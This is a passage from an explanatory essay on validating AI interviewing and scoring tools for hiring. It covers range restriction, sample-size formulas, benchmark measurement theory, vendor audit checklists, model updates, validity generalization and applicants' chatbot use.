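To be worth buying, the AI should do better than what the company would otherwise use. The study already includes the recruiters' ratings of the same transcripts, which can be compared with the AI's. The company can also randomly assign some applicants to an ordinary interview with a recruiter, as PSG did in the Philippines, to compare the two procedures as a whole.

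Comparing the recruiters' ratings with the AI's scores only among the people hired is unfair to the recruiters. Suppose that, across all applicants, the ratings and the scores each correlate .30 with performance and .50 with each other. If the company hires the top tenth by the recruiters' ratings, range restriction affects those ratings most. Among those hired, the correlation with performance falls to about .13 for the recruiters but only to .20 for the AI. The AI would seem clearly better, although the two are equally good. Because the company has both the ratings and the scores for every applicant, it can correct for range restriction.

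The company should also write down a simple scoring formula before the study begins, to compare with the AI. An applicant might get one point for a year of customer service, one for having stayed in a previous job for over a year, and up to three for a ten-minute exercise with a sample bill. The number of words the applicant said is another useful comparison. If it predicts performance as well as the AI does, the company is paying for an AI that a word count could replace.

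Because all these scores describe the same people, the sample size depends on how closely the scores agree. Let a and b be two scores' correlations with performance and c their correlation with each other. The company needs about

n = 7.85 × V/(a − b)²

where

V = (1 − a²)² + (1 − b²)² − 2c(1 − a² − b²) + ab(1 − a² − b² − c²)

The study needs about 720 people to tell a validity of .30 from one of .20 when the two scores correlate .50. V is smaller when the scores agree more closely, because chance differences between samples then affect both validities in much the same way.

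### Measurement theory for benchmarks

AI researchers have begun to ask similar questions about their own tests, which are mostly benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Much of this work builds on Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019; conference version 2021). The paper argues that many harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a quality and the data that stand in for it. One of its examples is a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whom a teacher-rating model scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

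Jacobs and Wallach ask for evidence that scores are stable over time, and for seven kinds of validity evidence, from whether the scores look plausible to what happens when people use them. They also distinguish predictive validity from computer scientists' usual check that a model works on new data of the same kind. HireVue's models, for example, predicted raters' marks on new answers well (.66) but job performance much less well (.24). Jacobs and Wallach left out agreement between raters, which they thought less relevant to quantitative methods. It is relevant to language models, because two versions can score the same person differently, just as two interviewers can.

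In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) want researchers to define a concept explicitly before building a test of it, so that people who aren't programmers can argue about the definition. In the billing job, experienced staff could discuss whether "staying calm under abuse" includes ending a call, but they could hardly do that by reading the AI's code. Wallach and colleagues also warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people. Passing a recruiters' certification exam would not make an AI a valid interviewer.

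Reviews of existing benchmarks suggest these habits are not yet common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they meant to measure, but only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The 53% is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The paper's eight recommendations, which come with a checklist, include defining the concept, sampling tasks properly and analysing errors.

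Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for convergent and discriminant evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks for the same ability did. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, was more closely related to reasoning scores than to other measures of bias. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge produced especially similar rankings, which is another reason for an employer not to use one AI's ratings to validate another's.

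A general factor can also be mistaken for a specific ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the abilities some statistical models extract from benchmark results often reflect little more than the language model's size. Kearns's alternative, in which size affects ability and ability affects scores, allows for measurement error and predicted results on new benchmarks better than an existing approach based on size. In hiring, scores meant to measure a specific ability could similarly reflect little more than fluency.

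Other recent papers address how to report results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends that developers publish results for each question, because a total score doesn't show which questions produced it. Publishing results from job interviews this way would expose applicants, but an employer could give the data to an independent auditor instead. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) organizes 730 recommendations from 52 studies into a framework that runs from design to publication. It does not cover testing AI agents.

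Nearly all this benchmark research treats the AI as the test taker, but in hiring the AI is the test and the applicants take it. Desai and colleagues calculated correlations across 53 models, whereas the electricity company needs a correlation across applicants. A model could get the highest score on every reasoning benchmark, and the company still wouldn't know whether the people the model ranks highly can explain a bill. Benchmark developers also don't have to deal with missing outcomes for applicants who weren't hired. Salaudeen and colleagues come closest to addressing these problems, since they warn about restricted ranges of scores and contaminated criteria, but their main worked example is a science exam for AI.

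Zhao and Wei coded 40 works on AI recruitment and found none that tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. They also point out that an agent can complete its tasks successfully without selecting people validly.

### Audits and checklists for hiring tools

Psychologists have written frameworks that start with the people an AI judges. *Auditing the AI Auditors* (Landers and Behrend, 2023) lists twelve components of a "psychological audit". Six concern the model, from its source data to its outputs. Three concern how the employer, the people affected and outside observers understand it. The other three apply throughout: cultural context, respect for persons, and the quality of the research behind the developer's claims. The framework is much broader than New York's audit, but it only tells auditors what to examine and leaves them to decide how much evidence is enough.

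*How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors* (2026) is a more practical guide from the SIOP Foundation, SIOP's charitable arm, and the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources. Written mainly by Michael and Emily Campion, it lists thirteen questions for buyers, with warning signs and requirements. One warning sign is a tool developed by entrepreneurs or technologists without expertise in assessment. Another is a lack of group differences that results from a lack of validity, which is also why a lottery passes a bias audit.

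Under the checklist, employers should require a validity study in their own organization. That is right for the electricity company but impractical for a firm that hires ten people a year, because it would need more than 13 years to collect 134 results. Such a firm would do better to ask for a pooled study of the same job at similar employers and to check the content against its own job analysis.

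The checklist also has two important gaps. It covers group differences in average scores but doesn't call for a test of differential prediction. And it doesn't cover which version of the model produced the evidence, or what the vendor will do when that version changes.

### When the model changes before the results arrive

The vendor may replace the model before the twelve-month results are in. The best solution is to keep the interview transcripts, so that the company can have the new version score them immediately and correlate the scores with performance data it already has.

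This comparison needs relatively few people because both versions judge the same transcripts. If the old version's scores correlate .30 with performance and the two versions' scores correlate .95 with each other, about 75 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to .20 in the new version's correlation with performance. If the two versions' scores correlate .90, the study needs about 150.

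These checks are useful even when the two versions agree closely, which a vendor may cite as a reason to skip them. If the versions correlate at .95 and the old version correlates at .30 with performance, the new version's correlation with performance could in principle be anywhere from −.01 to .58. The extremes are unlikely, since they would require all the disagreement between the versions to be related to performance in one direction. But the company has the outcomes, so it can calculate the correlation instead of guessing.

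Old transcripts can't validate a new interviewer, which would have asked different questions and received different answers. The company should therefore let the vendor update the scoring model more often than the interviewing model. It also doesn't have to repeat the whole study after every update. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* considers a full rerun after each release costly and often unnecessary, and would match the effort to the stakes and to how sensitive the claim is. For the billing job, the rules might be:

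| Change | What the company repeats |
|---|---|
| New wording in the scoring instructions | Score the stored transcripts again; compare rankings, averages and group differences |
| New scoring model | The same, plus the correlation with known performance, the group regressions and a new cut-off |
| New interviewing model or questions | The 100 repeated interviews, then a new study of prediction |
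| New duties, such as selling tariffs | The job analysis, then whichever evidence no longer fits |
| New kinds of applicants, or leaked questions | A comparison with the original applicants, then a new study if they differ much |

If the vendor insists on replacing the interviewing model every three months, the validation evidence will always be about an earlier model. The company could still use the AI to conduct interviews and have people judge the answers, but it shouldn't rely on the AI's ranking.

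The company also needs to keep some of the stored interviews, perhaps half, from the vendor. If the vendor tries fifty sets of instructions on the same 340 people and keeps the best, some of the apparent improvement will be luck. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some benchmark questions for a similar reason. Storing interviews also conflicts with the SIOP Foundation checklist's advice to keep data only as long as necessary, so the company should tell applicants from the start how long it will keep their interviews and why.

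### One system, thousands of jobs

A vendor may sell the same AI for thousands of jobs, and nobody will run a study for each. Psychologists faced this problem before AI. Many once believed they had to validate a test separately in every workplace, because results varied so much. In the 1970s, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation was due to chance in small samples. Validity generalization means pooling studies to see how much variation remains after accounting for chance.

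HireVue's five studies, for example, had an average correlation of .24 and about 225 people each, so chance alone should make their results vary with a standard deviation of about .063. The actual standard deviation was .027, so there is no sign that validity differed between the five employers. But four of them were call centres, so we can conclude almost nothing from this about nurses or accountants.

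The SIOP Principles also accept evidence from a closely similar job, and evidence built up from parts of jobs. If scores for explaining things clearly predict how well people explain bills, and a pharmacy job requires the same kind of explanation, some of the evidence may transfer. A job analysis has to show that the work is alike, since a matching job title isn't enough.

When a job has a little data of its own, the company can combine it with the pooled result:

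weight on local result = variance between jobs/(variance between jobs + sampling variance)

Suppose validity averages .24 across similar jobs, true validity varies between them with a standard deviation of .10, and a local study of 60 people gives an estimate of .10. The sampling variance is about .015, so the local result gets a weight of about .40 and the best estimate is .18. The local study alone would have made the tool look worse than it probably is.

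A product built on a language model may be a different test in each job. If the AI writes its own questions and scoring guide from each job description, evidence about one guide doesn't automatically apply to the next, so the vendor has to validate the whole procedure for writing them. It could pick twenty jobs at random from those it serves, collect performance data for about 70 people in each, and report how much validity varies across jobs. Random selection keeps the vendor from favouring convenient jobs, such as those in call centres.

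### Different questions for each candidate

The SIOP Foundation checklist says an interview should use consistent questions across candidates and over time. An AI that improvises follow-up questions breaks this rule. It might ask only one of two candidates for another example, and that candidate might then remember a much better one.

Some computerized exams give each person different questions but can still score everyone on one scale, because the testing company has estimated each question's difficulty from many earlier answers. Questions that an AI improvises have no known difficulty. A reasonable compromise is to ask everyone the same core questions and let the AI add a limited number of follow-ups from an approved list. The company running the study can then score each interview with and without the follow-ups to see which score predicts performance better, and should drop the follow-ups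 if they add nothing.

The study should also check whether the AI gives some groups more chances to improve an answer, which could be unfair even if the AI scores every transcript perfectly. To test this, actors could give the same scripted answers under different names and in different accents, and the company could compare the questions the AI asks them.

### Applicants who use AI

There is little evidence so far that chatbots have inflated test scores, at least on older kinds of test. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, examined large samples of job applicants who took two cognitive tests and a personality test before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Average scores barely changed, with some rising slightly and others falling. This is reassuring about those tests, but it may not apply to interviews, where a chatbot can write the whole answer. A stable average could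 also hide some cheating if other applicants' scores fell.

The SIOP Foundation checklist says vendors should run detection software and find out whether applicants who use language models get selected more often, but it also says no vendor can catch every case. The company could measure the effect directly, and more reliably, by inviting applicants to a second interview and randomly assigning half to do it at home and half in a supervised room. It would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of .40 standard deviations.

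The group at home is necessary because high scorers tend to score lower on a second interview even when nobody cheats. With a reliability of .65, people who scored 1.5 standard deviations above average the first time will average about 1.0 above the second time, because luck raised some of their first scores. An employer that retested only its best applicants under supervision might mistake this drop for cheating and accuse honest people.

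The company also has to decide what counts as cheating. If its billing staff will have an AI assistant on every call, an interview that bans one may be a poorer sample of the job than an interview that gives everyone the same assistant. The company should apply the same rule in the validation study and in later hiring.
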